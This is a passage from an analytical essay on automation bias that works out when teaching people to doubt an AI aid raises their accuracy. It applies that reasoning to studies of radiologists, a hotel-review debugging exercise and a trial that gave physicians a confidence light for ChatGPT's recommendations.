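Now suppose that a correction reduces F by a and G by b. The person loses r·(1 − h)·a by ignoring good advice and gains (1 − r)·h·b by ignoring bad advice. Accuracy rises only if:

(1 − r)·h·b > r·(1 − h)·a

If people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, F equals RAIR and 1 − G equals RSR. The correction then has to raise RSR enough to make up for any fall in RAIR.

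When a and b are equal, the person has become warier of all advice without getting better at telling good from bad. In that case a and b cancel, and so does the term r·h on each side. This leaves h > r, which means that doubt of this kind helps only people who are more accurate than the aid.

Take an aid that is right 90 percent of the time and a person who is right 70 percent of the time:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers correct |
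|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 95% | 80% | 90.1% |
| After a correction that makes the person warier of everything | 80% | 65% | 87.1% |
| After a correction that helps the person spot errors | 95% | 40% | 92.9% |

Someone who followed the aid blindly would be right 90 percent of the time, and the warier person does worse than that. To break even, wariness has to reduce how often people follow wrong advice by nearly four percentage points for every point it reduces how often they follow right advice.

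For each point lost on following right advice, the following of wrong advice must fall by a number of points that depends heavily on r and h. The next table gives this number. The last column uses 93 percent because 13 of 14 AutoCAMS students working without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly.

| How often the aid is right | Person alone is right 70% of the time | Person alone is right 93% of the time |
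|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 42 | 7.5 |

This may explain much of the disagreement between experiments. An AutoCAMS student who doubted a diagnosis could check the readings and usually find the real fault, so even fairly indiscriminate doubt was useful. Someone who doubts an AI's verdict on a hotel review can only guess. The value of doubt depends on how accurate people are when they don't follow the aid, and a trainer can often improve that accuracy more easily than people's judgement of the aid.

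The same cases are often hard for both people and aids, which makes doubting the aid less useful. Suppose the person in the first example is still right 70 percent of the time overall but only 40 percent of the time when the aid is wrong. The break-even rate then rises from about four points to six. If the person is instead right on 90 percent of the cases the aid gets wrong, the break-even rate is about three points.

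Doubting an aid can also look more useful in experiments than it would be at work, because the aids in experiments err so often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent correctly when it was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

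Those readers had a lot to gain from resisting wrong suggestions. But when the aid errs in 30 percent of cases, a person who is right 70 percent of the time without it only breaks even by doubting all its advice equally. If the aid erred in only 3 percent of cases, the same person would have to reduce their reliance on wrong advice by about 14 points for each point on right advice to break even. A course that improved scores in the experiment could therefore lower them in a clinic where the aid errs less often.

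### Stakes and the cost of checking

The inequality treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. Suppose the aid in the first example advises a hospital to send certain patients home. If staff follow wrong advice, a seriously ill patient goes home, whereas if they ignore correct advice, a healthy patient has unnecessary tests.

Out of 1,000 such recommendations, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The correction that makes staff warier of everything makes them 15 percentage points less likely to follow either kind. They ignore another 135 right recommendations, which leads to 40.5 new mistakes on average, and another 15 wrong ones, which avoids 10.5. The total rises by 30 mistakes, but nearly all the new mistakes are unnecessary tests.

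If sending an ill patient home is 20 times as harmful as unnecessary tests, the staff avoid 210 units of harm and cause 40.5. The correction is worthwhile, even though it makes them less accurate and evaluators who counted only correct decisions would reject it.

The staff also have to spend time working out 150 more cases without the aid. If the time spent on each case counts as half a unit of harm, the benefit drops from 169.5 units to 94.5, and if it counts as more than about 1.1 units, the benefit disappears.

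Unequal stakes can also be a reason to doubt an aid less. When an aid warns of a fire, ignoring a correct warning is usually worse than investigating a false one. Trainers who want people to question an aid should therefore identify which of its outputs are safe to question. It would make sense for the hospital to teach staff to be wary when the aid advises sending a patient home but to act promptly when it advises keeping them in.

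### An exercise in finding errors

In a debugging exercise, He and colleagues had people examine an AI's mistakes, hoping to teach them when to believe it. The exercise shows what can happen when people have little else to rely on. The AI was right on eight of every ten hotel reviews, while participants who had its help averaged 64 percent.

The AI highlighted the words that had most influenced each verdict. In the exercise, participants judged the verdicts and corrected the highlights. One group started with the examples where the AI did best, another started with those where it did worst, and a third saw the examples in random order. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

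Across the three groups that did the exercise, the four-point fall in accuracy was significant. The eight-point fall in RAIR just missed the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The pattern was clearest in the group that saw the bad examples first, where RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29. That fall was significant in one test but not in a follow-up test.

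The researchers found no significant difference when they compared all four groups, including the controls. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the exercise helped, but it does not prove that it made people worse. Some of the decline could be due to fatigue, since participants spent about 51 minutes on the study.

In the group that saw bad examples first, RSR rose by two points, from 0.59 to 0.61, while RAIR fell by 14 points. Taken at face value, this is a poor trade. With an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, losing seven points of RAIR for each point of RSR gained improves accuracy only for people who can judge at least about 97 percent of reviews correctly by themselves.

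The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was. He and colleagues call the eight examples balanced between right and wrong advice, although they list six as wrong. Either way, the AI erred in at least half of the examples but in only a fifth of the ordinary reviews. Someone who took the exercise as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was little better than chance.

Most participants did not need to hear that the AI could be wrong. Before the exercise, the groups that did it estimated on average that the AI had been right on six reviews in ten, when it had been right on eight. Their estimates hardly changed afterwards, apart from a small, non-significant drop among those who saw the bad examples first. A short questionnaire beforehand could have shown that most participants already had too little faith in the AI to need a correction designed for people who trust machines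 too much.

The least accurate quarter of participants underrated the AI most, estimating that it was right 4.7 times in ten, compared with 6.9 for the most accurate quarter. Nobody received feedback on the ordinary reviews, so people may have judged the AI by how often it agreed with them. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will agree with any AI only half the time. But participants were grouped by their accuracy after seeing the advice, so those who trusted the AI more may have scored higher because they followed it.

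He and colleagues advise against giving users a bad first impression of an AI. Their evidence is suggestive at most, because the order of the examples had no significant effect. In the second batch of reviews, 14 people in the group that saw the good examples first roughly matched or beat the AI's accuracy without simply copying it. Nine people did so in each of the other two exercise groups, as did 11 in the control group, which did no exercise.

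### A warning light for physicians

A designer can tell users which advice to doubt instead of giving them a general lesson about errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had been trained to use language models, but in the group's earlier trial, 20 hours of such training had not fully protected physicians against such errors.

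Some physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. They were given a numerical rating of each recommendation too, with a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating came from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), each of which produced a confidence score for the recommendation. The light was red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100 percent, and green only if all three scores were 100 percent. A standard warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

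Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had seen the additions. Physicians who had seen them scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. The scoring rules, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces from the trial's registration, gave 18 points for the best leading diagnosis and at most one for each supporting detail. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with the right one could therefore raise a score considerably.

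The published summary does not separate results for right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the physicians became better at telling the two apart or just warier of all advice. With half the recommendations wrong, general wariness would help any physician who is right more than half the time alone, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A physician who is right 70 percent of the time alone would have to follow advice 38 percentage points less often, whether it was right or wrong, to become 7.6 points more accurate. This comparison is rough because the scores measured reasoning as well as final diagnoses.

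It is also unclear whether the additions corrected a belief or supplied new information. The accuracy figure addresses a belief, because it shows how often ChatGPT errs in general. But ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests was presumably well above 50 percent, so physicians who took the figure literally would have trusted these particular recommendations too much.

The coloured light reflected three other models' assessments of the case in front of the physician, which no general lesson could have provided. It gave physicians reason to doubt some recommendations more and the rest less, without changing their overall view of ChatGPT. Suppose, using invented figures, that a physician correctly believes 90 percent of the recommendations are right, and that the light turns red for 80 percent of wrong ones and 10 percent of right ones. A red light then lowers the probability that a recommendation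 is right from 90 percent to about 53 percent, while the absence of a red light raises it to about 98 percent.

Yet the light may work only for people who already accept that the aid can err. A physician who was 99.9 percent sure that a recommendation was right would still be 99.2 percent sure after seeing the same red light, and might reasonably ignore it. The accuracy figure could make such a physician take the light seriously. Testing this would require four groups of physicians, with one shown the figure, one the light, one both and one neither.

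Designers would also need to test the light on errors that a model makes by itself. Other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has planted but miss the mistakes that language models tend to make, because they are prone to the same ones. One of the three judges, GPT-5.1, rated advice from a ChatGPT product of the same generation. A physician who learned to trust the green light could then become complacent about the light, which is itself a second automated aid.

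The light would also be less useful if errors were rarer. Physicians who decide alone whenever the invented light is red follow 10 percentage points less of the right advice and 80 points less of the wrong advice than someone who follows everything, a ratio of eight to one. For a physician who is right 70 percent of the time, this raises accuracy from 90 to 92.9 percent. But if the recommendations were right 99 percent of the time, the ratio would have to be about 42 to one to break even, so the same light would do more harm than good. About 107 of every 1,000 recommendations would have a red light, and only eight of those would be wrong. The light would then improve accuracy only if physicians responded to it with a careful check that was right at least about 93 percent of the time.
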